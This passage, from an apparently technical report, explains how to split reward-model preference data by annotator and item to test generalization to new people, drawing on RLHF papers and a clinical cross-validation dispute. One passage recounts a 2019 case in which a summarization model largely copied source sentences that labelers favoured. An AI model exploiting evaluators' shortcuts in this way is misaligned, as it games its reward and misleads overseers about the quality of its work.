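# Splitting preference data by annotator to test generalization to new people

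## What preference data records and why it matters who is held out

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's responses, giving higher scores to those that people are more likely to prefer. Developers fit it to choices that people, called annotators, have made between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). There are usually few annotators, and most of the system's many users are not among them.

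To test a reward model, developers set aside some of the data, train the model on the rest and count how often it predicts the choices they set aside. If they hold out prompts and responses but leave the same annotators on both sides of the split, the test measures how well the model predicts those annotators' choices on new material. Splitting the data by annotator means keeping every choice by certain people out of training, so the test measures how well the model predicts the choices of people it has no information about.

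### The preference record

A preference dataset is a long list of small records. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset whose participants wrote their own prompts and rated the answers.

| Field | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | h | a pseudonymous code for one participant |
| Prompt | x | a question about who the South African president is |
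| First response | y | Jacob Zuma |
| Second response | y′ | Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a current source |
| Choice | z | the second response |

The prompt and its two responses together make up an item. An annotator can produce many records in one sitting. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that annotators ranked four to nine responses to a prompt for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

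Liu and colleagues print their example without the first row, which gives a code for the annotator. Many datasets have also lacked such a code, and without one nobody can split the data by person. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recounts that HelpSteer2 originally gave only the mean score from five annotators and that its makers added the individual annotations later.

### From choices to scores

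Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

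Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to lower the average of this quantity over all records:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss on a record is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

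These formulas do not include the annotator, h. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that the model therefore treats the chance that someone prefers y as an average over people. They imagine a subjective question on which 51% of the audience want one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of people every time, and drawing answers in proportion to their popularity fails everyone about half the time. A model that leaves out the annotator is a pooled reward model, since it gives a response the same score whoever is asking. A personalized reward model also uses some information about the individual.

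A second weakness, which Barreto and colleagues mention only briefly, is that the average is taken over annotators and describes users only if the two groups are alike. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) attaches the same condition to Anthropic's own model. It reports that differences in score matched the actual frequency of people's choices well, and concludes that the scores could predict people's preferences, provided the crowdworkers represented those people well.

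The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Random guessing yields 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, and it always measures agreement with particular people's choices. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) makes this explicit by predicting one person's held-out pairs with a model fitted to everybody, a model fitted to a randomly chosen other person, and a model fitted to that person.

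### The writer, the judge and the person served

Papers on preference data often use the word "user" for the person who writes the prompt, the person who judges the responses, and someone else who later receives answers from the deployed model.

In the InstructGPT project, the prompt writers, annotators and eventual users were mostly different people. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts, about 40 contractors judged the responses, and the resulting model served a wider public. The researchers split their data by "user ID", so that no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the test set. This holds out prompt writers rather than annotators, so the same contractors can have judged items in both sets. The researchers also warned that a labeler who reads only the prompt may misunderstand what its writer wanted.

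Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves and then picked the better of two replies. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did something similar, judging answers to queries taken from their own ChatGPT histories. One person can hold all three positions when a company asks its customers to compare responses as they work, the arrangement that *Users as Annotators* (2025) studies. The company then has less control over the comparisons, because it can monitor annotators it hires, whereas a customer in a hurry may click on either response.

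In this report, an annotator is the person who judges responses, whatever name a paper uses, and a user is the person served. If annotators write their own prompts, holding out a person also removes that person's topics from training, so a drop in accuracy may come from unfamiliar topics as much as from unfamiliar tastes.

### Random error, stable differences and the agreement rate

Two people who judge the same item may choose differently because they want different things, or because one of them was tired. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from psychology and survey research that separates the possibilities. They write the error in a label as a sum of three parts:

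$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The first part depends on item j, which may be hard for everyone. The second depends on annotator i and persists across items. The third changes from one occasion t to the next. In the paper's fact-checking examples, an annotator without medical knowledge who twice marks a true claim about vitamin D as false shows a stable difference. An annotator who first accepts and later rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth has made a random error. Preferences often have no correct answer to deviate from, and the paper extends the model to tasks where the truth itself varies by person.

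Random error in annotators' choices lowers a model's accuracy on known and new annotators alike, because no model can predict it. Stable differences between annotators persist from one item to the next, so a model can learn the preferences of the people in its training data and predict wrongly for someone who doesn't share them. A test on new people can reveal this second kind of error.

The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, which is how often two annotators give the same answer on the same item. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85%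 for the most proficient on the easiest.

How often annotators agree also limits how accurate a pooled reward model can be. Suppose any two annotators agree 72% of the time. If every item divides people in the same proportion, the split must be about 83 to 17, and a perfect model that always sides with the majority scores 83%. If people are instead unanimous on 44% of the items and evenly split on the rest, the agreement rate is still 72%, but the perfect model scores only 72%. Other patterns of disagreement give a maximum score between these two. An accuracy in the seventies can therefore be close to the best possible, and comparing accuracies across datasets makes little sense without knowing how much their annotators agree.

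Researchers can't use the agreement rate to distinguish random error from stable differences between people. To do that, they have to ask the same person the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten participants, repeating the questions after three days with the earlier answers hidden. Participants chose the same side in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where the first answer had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that not every disagreement between two people reflects a difference in values, since individuals often change their own answers.

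A majority vote can't show whether labelers disagree because of lapses of attention or personal quirks, since it cancels out both. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but canceling either one could have produced that gain. They usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

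Inconsistency does not always average out, either. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority judgment on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also point out that annotators can differ consistently for reasons that have little to do with taste. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Splitting the data by annotator would detect this difference but would not show whether it came from the people or from vague instructions.

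### Known and new annotators, known and new items

Two questions describe any test record: did its annotator appear in training, and did its item? Together they give a grid of four cells.

| | Item also in training | New item |
|---|---|---|
| **Known annotator** | Nothing new except, at most, the label | Item split |
| **New annotator** | Annotator split | Double split |

Suppose the training data include Ana's choices but none of Chen's, and Ana judged item 1 while nobody in training judged item 2. Testing the model on Ana's choice for item 2 is an item split. This is the usual way to test, and when each item has only one label, holding out records at random usually has the same effect. Testing on Chen's choice for item 1 is an annotator split. The training data already contain the prompt, both responses and Ana's answer, so if Chen agrees with Ana, the model can predict Chen's choice correctly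 from memory alone. Testing on Chen's choice for item 2 is a double split, since neither Chen nor item 2 appears in the training data. Testing on Ana's choice for item 1 mostly measures how well the model fits its training data.

The most useful comparison is in the right-hand column of the grid. The annotator gap is accuracy on new items from known annotators minus accuracy on new items from new annotators. A model that scores 74% on the first and 70% on the second has a gap of four points. Because both sets of items are new, memory of particular items cannot explain the gap. Barreto and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between intra-user generalization, to new items from the people in the data, and inter-user generalization, to anyone in the target population.

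### Small teams and a warning from 2019

Who is in the test set matters more when fewer people label the data, and early labeling teams were very small. The InstructGPT researchers deliberately hired only about 40 contractors because close communication was easier with a small full-time group, and only one contractor judged most comparisons. They acknowledged that the group did not represent the people who would use the model. At Anthropic, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers identified their most productive workers. Anthropic's standard test set was 5% of the comparisons. When so few people do most of the labeling, any split that ignores annotator identity will put the same people in both the training and test sets.

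Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had warned of this danger earlier, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They bought labels from Scale AI, fitted a reward model to them, trained language models on its scores, and then had Scale's labelers judge the results. They called this way of testing "perilous" because success would show that the model had learned to produce text these labelers liked, but not that the labelers were rewarding what the researchers cared about. Training also rewarded the model for exploiting any quirks in how the labeling was done.

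Their own summarization results support this. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Yet the model had copied 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles whole from the source. The researchers suspected that labelers, who were told to penalize inaccuracy, had been checking for copied text because that was quick. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries or four story continuations, the researchers also agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with Scale's labelers only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on continuations. Random guessing would give 25%.

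Ziegler and colleagues worried about a whole pool of labelers, a broader concern than whether particular individuals appear in both training and test. Holding out some of Scale's labelers might not have exposed the copying problem, since the held-out labelers would have had the same instructions and the same reason to hurry. It would at least have shown whether the model had fitted the habits of a few individuals. The InstructGPT team later took a step in this direction by hiring a separate set of labelers who produced no training data.

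Outsiders can rarely check any of this for commercial models. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and that it is an open question whether choices made in that setting transfer to downstream users. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis finding that major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no account of how Google trained or screened the labelers for its early Gemini models, and no figure for the amount of preference data.

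*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a public dataset with 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. The dataset has enough people to hold out several hundred and still train on thousands.

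## Which split supports which claim about deployment

A developer who reports that a reward model predicts 72% of held-out choices usually wants to claim that the model will rank responses well for the product's users. Whether the figure supports that claim depends on who those users are, what they will ask about and what information the model will have about them. The developer should settle these points before splitting the data, so that the test annotators differ from the training annotators in the same way that future users will differ from all the annotators.

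Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) proposed this rule for medical predictions in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the related argument that researchers who try to represent disagreement among people, instead of averaging it away, must state whose preferences define success when they claim it.

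### Intra-user and inter-user generalization

Barreto and colleagues put the choice in mathematical form. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the users a developer cares about and $\hat{\mathcal{H}}$ the smaller set of annotators who supplied the training data. A distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes how often each user turns up, which prompts that user writes, which responses appear and which one the user chooses. The model c predicts the choice, and the loss ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction. Intra-user generalization means a low value of

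$$L_{\text{intra}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(c(H,X,Y,Y'),Z)\,\big|\,H\in\hat{\mathcal{H}}\big]$$

and inter-user generalization means a low value of

$$L_{\text{inter}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(c(H,X,Y,Y'),Z)\big]$$

The capital letters stand for random draws of the person, prompt, responses and choice. The first quantity is the average penalty on new data from existing annotators. The second is the same average over all users, including the annotators.

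Inter-user generalization is therefore slightly different from performance on new people. Write A with a subscript for accuracy on new items, and let π be the share of the product's use that comes from annotators. With G for the annotator gap, the accuracy over all users follows:

$$G = A_{\text{known}} - A_{\text{new}}, \qquad A_{\text{all}} = A_{\text{known}} - (1-\pi)\,G$$

In the earlier example, the model scored 74% on known annotators and 70% on new ones. If 40 contractors label data for a service with millions of users, π is practically zero and the developer should expect 70%. If half of the use comes from people who also supplied the labels, the developer should expect 72%. The formula assumes that the held-out annotators resemble the users who never labeled anything.

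The gap in accuracy between known and new people may arise because one group is easier to predict. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) divided 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into 20 known and 20 new ones. An off-the-shelf reward model that had not been fitted to either group scored 56.3% on the known workers and 57.3% on the new ones. A gap of about a point in either direction can thus appear before a model is fitted to anyone's preferences. Scoring the unfitted model on both groups is an easy way to find out how much of a gap to discount.

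Researchers do not always test the kind of generalization their method could offer. Variational preference learning (VPL), a personalized reward model, condenses a person's past choices into a short numerical code, so it could in principle work for new people. But Barreto and colleagues point out that its developers tested only intra-user generalization, which is generalization to new choices by people already in the training data.

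### Four deployments

| Deployment | Test annotators | What the model has about each of them | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for a fixed team of editors | The same editors | Their earlier choices | Item split |
| A public assistant that knows nothing about its users | New people | Nothing | Double split |
| An assistant that learns from a newcomer's first choices | New people | A few labeled choices | Double split with adaptation examples |
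| A launch in another country | People from a country absent from training | Whatever the product will have at launch | Whole population held out |

Suppose a publisher's twelve editors compare drafts, and the publisher trains a reward model to rank future drafts for the same twelve. Each editor's comparisons should appear in both the training and test sets. Holding out three editors would estimate how well the model works for new editors, which the publisher doesn't need to know, and would test the model without the data from those three that it will have in use.

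The choice of split can reverse a conclusion about deployment. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how individuals rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding each annotator's code number to the input raised accuracy considerably on new texts rated by known annotators, but hardly at all for new annotators. Someone building a public product should ignore the first result. A publisher building a tool for the editors who supplied its training ratings should rely on it, because every request will come from a known editor. The same holds for a company that collects comparisons from its customers and keeps serving those customers.

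The publisher should still split by date. For predicting a known patient's future condition, Saeb and colleagues recommend training on earlier records and testing on later ones. A random split would let the model learn from choices made after the ones it has to predict. Training on choices through June and testing on July also shows whether the editors' tastes have drifted.

Most users of a public assistant supplied no labels, and they ask their own questions. If the assistant knows nothing about them, the matching test evaluates a pooled reward model on a double split, which holds out both annotators and prompts.

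An annotator split is easier to pass. Orlikowski and colleagues allowed the same text to appear in training and test as long as the annotators differed. One of their datasets has 350 conversations, 104 annotators and 36,050 safety ratings, so nearly every annotator rated nearly every conversation. A model tested on a new annotator there has already been trained on almost every test conversation, along with dozens of other people's ratings of it. This split suits a product that reuses its material, such as a help desk that picks from prewritten replies many annotators have already judged. It overstates how well a reward model will score responses nobody has seen before.

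**A newcomer's first choices.** An assistant might show each new customer a few pairs of answers and adjust to the ones the customer picks. Barreto and colleagues divide the work of such a system into training, which uses all the annotators' choices to fit a large set of shared parameters, and adaptation, which fits a few personal parameters to the newcomer's choices while the shared ones stay fixed. A test has to reproduce both steps. Bose and colleagues do so with four sets of data:

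- choices by known annotators, for training;
- other choices by the same annotators, to test new items;
- a few choices by each new person, for adaptation;
- the new people's remaining choices, to test the adapted model.

A claim about deployment to new people should include the number of adaptation examples per person. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, tested adaptation with 30, 100 and 300 preference pairs per new person. Few customers would complete 300 comparisons when they sign up, so a result at 300 applies to people who have used the product for a while.

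A reward model that looks up a learned code for each annotator can't be tested on new annotators without modification, because it has no code for them. Dong and colleagues therefore added two workarounds to their comparison. One gives each new annotator the model of the most similar existing user, and the other trains the pooled model a little further on the new annotator's own preference pairs.

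Holding out annotators at random doesn't test how a model will do in a new country, because other annotators from the same country stay in training. Suppose 100 of 2,000 annotators live in Brazil and a developer holds out a random fifth of all annotators. About 20 Brazilians will be in the test set and 80 in training. The test then measures how the model does on more Brazilians after learning from 80 of them, and Brazilians count for only a twentieth of the average accuracy. To estimate how the model will do when it launches in Brazil, the developer has to keep all 100 Brazilians out of training and report the model's accuracy on them separately.

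*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing a model before and after a developer gathers local data. It takes PRISM participants from seven countries and assigns 85% of the people in each country to training and 15% to the test. It then tests two reward models on the test participants' preferences, an off-the-shelf model and a version tuned on other people from the same country.

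| Country | Off-the-shelf model | Tuned on compatriots |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% |
| New Zealand | 56.6% | 62.6% |
| Chile | 54.5% | 60.0% |
| Canada | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| Israel | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Australia | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| South Africa | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Average | 58.6% | 62.1% |

In Mexico the off-the-shelf model did barely better than guessing, and in South Africa tuning on local data made the model slightly worse. A single average over countries would have hidden both results. The gains may also overstate the effect of local preferences, because tuning also trained the model on PRISM's kind of conversation. A third model tuned on PRISM participants from other countries would separate the two effects.

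Some tests hold out subgroups rather than whole populations. *CuMA* (2026), which presents a method for adapting language models to cultural values, sorts 65 nations into nine cultural clusters and holds out certain combinations of age, gender and education within countries. Because the model has already trained on other people from the same cluster, good results support a claim about new demographic groups in familiar cultures. This is weaker than a claim about countries absent from the training data.

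A model can predict a country's average preference correctly and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a country with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that predicts the reverse gets the national figure of 50% exactly right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A developer planning a launch therefore needs results for groups within the country, as far as the number of test annotators allows.

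Holding out people also cannot correct for responses missing from the candidates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared the values in the answers they preferred with the values in answers from 21 language models. The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. If people in the new country want such an answer, a test built from the old candidates shows only which of the available answers they dislike least. The developer would have to generate new candidates as well as find new annotators.

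### Three levels of information about a new person

A model may know nothing about a new person, it may have a profile such as age, country and education, or it may have a few of that person's labeled choices. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, write these conditions as ∅ for no information, D for demographics and Eₙ for n example ratings. They measure how much a description g of the raters is worth by how far it lowers the loss on held-out raters:

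$$I(g) = H(\mathcal{Y}\mid\mathcal{X}) - H(\mathcal{Y}\mid\mathcal{X}, g(R))$$

The first term is the average loss of the content-only baseline, a model trained and tested without any information about the rater. The second is the average loss of the same model trained and tested with the description. If the description doesn't help the model, the difference is about zero.

Sorensen and colleagues randomly assigned half of the raters to training and half to testing, and repeated this five times. On their four large datasets, example ratings improved predictions the most. Demographics added little, except in a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was among the attributes. That survey has only 77 questions and about 10,000 respondents, so in practice the test is an annotator split, with new people answering questions that also appear in training.

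The same researchers also tried "value profiles", short descriptions of a person's values in plain language. These kept more than 70% of the useful information in the example ratings. A language model wrote each profile from the person's own ratings, so the profiles belong in the same category as labeled choices. To use one for a new person, a product would first have to collect their ratings or ask about their values in a questionnaire.

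*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why demographic profiles help so little in predicting individuals' judgments. In three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings, no single demographic attribute accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation among people who judged the same item. Agreement rates for pairs of annotators from the same group and pairs from different groups differed by at most 3.1 percentage points, while overall agreement ranged from 63% to 71%. Demographic information did improve predictions of group and population averages, because averaging cancels much of the individual variation. A profile can therefore help estimate how a country will react on average, even if it is nearly useless for predicting what one resident will choose.

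Each level of information about a person also has its own maximum accuracy, so scores from different levels cannot be compared directly. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B and everyone's preference is stable. With no information about the person, the best strategy is to always predict A, which is right 60% of the time. Suppose a profile then divides people into two equal groups, and 80% of one group and 40% of the other prefer A. Predicting A for the first group and B for the second is right 70% of the time. If a person's preference can be inferred exactly from their earlier choices, the maximum is 100%.

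A pooled model that scores 60% on this item therefore does as well as its level allows, while a personalized model that scores 68% after seeing several choices has missed much of what it could have learned. Ranking the two by accuracy would favor the personalized model for having information that the pooled model never received. The 68% score is irrelevant to a developer whose product collects no choices. A more informative report would give the score at each level for the same test people and items, next to the content-only baseline.

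Unequal amounts of information can distort the annotator gap too. In one test with simulated users, Bose and colleagues gave the models 45 choices from each known user and nine from each new one. VPL scored 93.9% on the known users and 84.1% on the new ones in the moderately diverse setting. The ten-point gap could exist because the users were new or because the model had a fifth as many choices from each of them. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) has a similar imbalance in its test on Reddit summaries, with 100 or 150 pairs per known annotator and 50 per new one.

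On PRISM, by contrast, Bose and colleagues had an average of 3.84 examples per known annotator and 3.87 per new one, which makes the annotator gap much easier to interpret. Known annotators still have one advantage, because their choices helped to shape the shared part of the model. The annotator gap should measure that advantage.

### The clinical dispute over subject-wise and record-wise tests

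Medical researchers argued over a similar choice in 2017. They usually test a program by cross-validation, which means dividing the data into parts and using each part in turn as the test set. Record-wise cross-validation assigns individual measurements to the parts at random, while subject-wise cross-validation keeps all of a person's measurements in the same part.

Saeb and colleagues illustrate the danger of record-wise testing with four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 meters per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten measurements. In a record-wise test, a program given a speed of 0.4 can match it to the slow healthy person's other nine measurements, so it scores 100%. In a subject-wise test, the program is trained without any of that person's measurements, and it scores about 50%.

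Their example with real data used phone sensors carried by 30 people during six activities, such as sitting and walking. The record-wise error was about 2% however many people they included, while the subject-wise error fell from 27% with two people to around 7% with 30. In a simulation where they could measure the true error on additional people, the subject-wise estimate was closer to it. Of the 62 papers they reviewed on models meant for new patients, 28 used the record-wise method. The median error was 5.6% in those papers and 13.0% in the others. The papers studied different problems, so the review alone does not show that the method caused the difference.

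Max Little, who reviewed the paper, disagreed with it in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), which has three separately signed parts. Little accepted that programs can appear to diagnose people when they have only learned to recognize them, but doubted that splitting by person solves the problem. If each person's measurements form a separate cluster, removing a person removes a whole region of the data from training. The program then has too little to learn from, and the subject-wise test may overstate its error.

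Little also warned that the split does not remove other false cues. If all the healthy participants happen to be younger, a program can detect age instead of disease in both new and known people, and readers may trust the result because the researchers followed the approved procedure. Little advised running both tests, treating an unexpected difference between their results as a warning, and then finding and removing its cause.

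Saeb and colleagues replied that a program meant to diagnose new people has to be tested on new people. They wrote that with record-wise testing of a small group, one could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They granted that even subject-wise tests can be too optimistic, because developers who repeatedly look at the results start tuning their programs to the test subjects. They added that the subjects must be a random sample of the population the program will serve.

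The third contributor, Gaël Varoquaux, drew a distinction that settles most of the disagreement. To estimate the error for new patients (inter-user generalization), researchers have to average over people, so all of a person's data must fall on one side of the split. To estimate how well a program follows a known patient over time (intra-user generalization), they have to treat the person as fixed, so that patient's data belong on both sides. Varoquaux had also left out entire imaging sites to learn whether a brain-scan test would work elsewhere, which is the medical counterpart of holding out a country.

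Little's statistical argument treats every measurement, including the next one, as an independent draw from one fixed mixture of people. That assumption holds for a device that monitors the 30 patients it trained on, so Little's case for the record-wise test is sound there. It fails for a clinic whose next patient has never been measured, where Saeb and colleagues are right to call for a subject-wise test.

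An annotator's identity reveals less about a preference label than a patient's identity reveals about a diagnosis. All of a patient's records carry the same diagnosis, whereas an annotator may prefer the first response on one item and the second on the next, so their identity reveals only a tendency. The sensor study is a closer parallel because each person performed all six activities, and its record-wise error was still far too low. Testing a reward model on known annotators could also understate its error on new ones, though probably by less.

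Little's worry about missing data matters most for small labeling teams. If a developer has five annotators and holds out one, training loses a fifth of the tastes, and the final model, trained on all five, may serve new people somewhat better than the test suggests. With thousands of annotators, the loss is negligible. The warning about age applies to teams of any size. The copied summaries that pleased Scale AI's labelers are a likely example of such a false cue.

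The random sampling condition is harder to meet for reward models than for clinical studies that recruit from the patients the treatment is for, because companies hire annotators for their availability, skill and price. A double split among 40 contractors supports a claim about the next contractor hired the same way. Extending that claim to the public requires separate evidence that contractors and the public have similar preferences.

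Running both tests, as Little advised, gives the annotator gap, which is the difference between their results. In a diagnostic program, a large gap points to a false cue that the developer should remove. In a reward model, it may instead reflect real differences in taste, which a tool for a fixed team of editors should use.

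## How to build a split by annotator

An annotator split requires knowing who made each choice, so a developer starts with the annotator identifiers. The developer then divides the people and the items, chooses the model's settings using data from people outside the final test, and trains a second model for comparison.

### Finding out who labeled what

A usable identifier is a code that stays with one person through every session and batch of work, and it doesn't have to reveal a name. PRISM's codes are pseudonymous, yet two years after people gave their ratings, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants back and used the codes to link 530 of them to their old ratings. The Reddit comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, usually called Reddit TL;DR, also include a code for each worker, which appears in the sample record OpenAI published with the data.

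Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, known as Anthropic HH, have no code identifying the annotator. The data catalog Baselight lists only two columns for its copy, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. Outside researchers can therefore hold out items from this dataset but not annotators.

Even where annotator codes exist, a vendor may issue new ones for every batch. The developer can check by counting the codes that appear in more than one batch. If the same team worked for months and no code recurs, the codes identify batches of work rather than people.

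One person may also have several codes, for instance after opening a second account or working through two vendors. If one account goes into training and the other into the test, the test includes someone whose choices the model was trained on. Payment details, login addresses or the vendor's records can show which accounts to merge. The developer should merge them before dropping anyone for labeling too little, because a five-comparison minimum would otherwise exclude someone who made four comparisons on each of three accounts. If it is unclear whether two accounts belong to the same person, both can go on the same side of the split. An account shared by two people does less harm because all its choices stay on one side, but a personalized model will learn a blend of their tastes.

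### Dividing the people

Some annotators label far more than others. In a workforce as uneven as Anthropic's, a random fifth of the people could easily account for 10% of the comparisons or for 30%. To prevent this, the developer can sort annotators by how many labels they gave, cut the list into blocks with similar totals, and draw the same share of people at random from each block. If annotators also differ in a way that matters to the product, such as country or professional training, the developer should divide the blocks by that trait too.

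*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tests a method in which a language model writes a short description of a person from that person's earlier choices. The researchers assigned 40% of people to training, 10% to validation and 50% to the test, and balanced the groups by volume. The people came from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better answer.

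On PRISM, the groups ended up with 280, 65 and 378 people, close to the plan. On Chatbot Arena, they ended up with 23, 19 and 89. Ryan and colleagues had divided people into groups before filtering the data. The filters removed questions that left no room for personal taste and pairs on which five language models all agreed, which cut the Arena users from 1,004 to 131. If the filters had removed the same share of each group, about 52 of those 131 people would have been in training, not 23. It is safer to filter before dividing the people, or at least to recount the groups after filtering.

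Filtering also limits what a test can show. It kept only 1,338 of the original 33,000 Arena comparisons, all on questions where reasonable people might differ, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary user questions.

*One Adapts to Any*, the Meta Reward Modeling paper, uses a simpler split that follows Bose and colleagues. Half the people are "seen" and half "unseen", with about 643 in each half for PRISM and 20 for Reddit TL;DR. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random splits so that the result would not depend on any one of them. They also averaged accuracy over people, which stops the heaviest labelers from dominating the score.

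Researchers comparing methods can hold out half the annotators for a broad test. A developer who wants to know how a particular product will perform usually needs more annotators in training, and might hold out a fifth.

### Dividing the items

Suppose 100 annotators each label 50 items chosen at random from a set of 1,000. That makes 5,000 labels, or five per item on average. The developer holds out 20 annotators and, independently, 200 items.

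| | 800 training items | 200 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| **80 training annotators** | about 3,200 labels | about 800 labels |
| **20 held-out annotators** | about 800 labels | about 200 labels |

The 80 training annotators gave 4,000 labels, and four fifths of them, or 3,200, are on training items. The model trains only on those 3,200.

The upper right cell is the item split and the lower right cell is the double split. The difference in accuracy between them is the annotator gap. The lower left cell is the annotator split, and comparing it with the double split shows how much accuracy the model gains when the test items were also in its training data.

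The developer should divide items by prompt, so that all pairs from one ranking go to either training or test. Otherwise, some test prompts would also appear in training.

Holding out both annotators and items removes 36% of the training data. If the developer holds out a share a of the annotators and a share b of the items, the training set contains (1 − a)(1 − b) of the labels and the double split contains only ab. With equal shares, the 5,000 labels divide as follows.

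| Share held out of each | Training | Each mixed cell | Double split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,050 | 450 | 50 |
| 20% | 3,200 | 800 | 200 |
| 30% | 2,450 | 1,050 | 450 |
| 50% | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

Holding out 10% instead of 20% adds 850 labels to the training set but leaves only 50 for the test that matters most for a public product. The developer can retrain on all 5,000 labels after the test, including those held out, so the released model will probably be a little better than the tested one.

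Rotating the held-out groups makes fuller use of the data. The developer divides the annotators into five groups of 20 and the items into five groups of 200, then trains once for each of the 25 combinations, leaving out one group of each. Every label falls into the double split exactly once, so all 5,000 contribute to the strictest test. To save computation, the developer can instead pair each group of annotators with a different group of items. This takes five training runs and tests about 1,000 labels, but still holds out every person and every item once.

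Bose and colleagues ran a double split on simulated users, whose preferences they built by mixing the scores of ten reward models. They set aside 1,000 of 10,402 prompts for testing and tested both known and new users on all of them, so neither group could get easier items. When human annotators each judge a small part of the material, the developer can come close to this by balancing the items in the two right-hand cells by topic.

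### Why each cell needs its own score

If the developer in the example had drawn 1,000 of the 5,000 labels at random for testing, nearly all of them would have been in the easiest cell, where both the annotator and the item also appear in training. Each annotator has 49 other labels, most of which would have been in training. If every item has five labels, the chance that an item's other four are all in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Roughly 998 of the 1,000 test labels would therefore have been in that cell.

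Biologists encountered this problem earlier with programs that predict whether two proteins bind. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither occurred in the training data. They tested seven prediction methods on yeast and human proteins, and every method's performance differed significantly among the three classes. Random test sets consisted almost entirely of pairs in which both proteins occurred in the training data, as the next table shows for human proteins.

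| Proteins also in training | Share of a random test set | Share of all possible human pairs |
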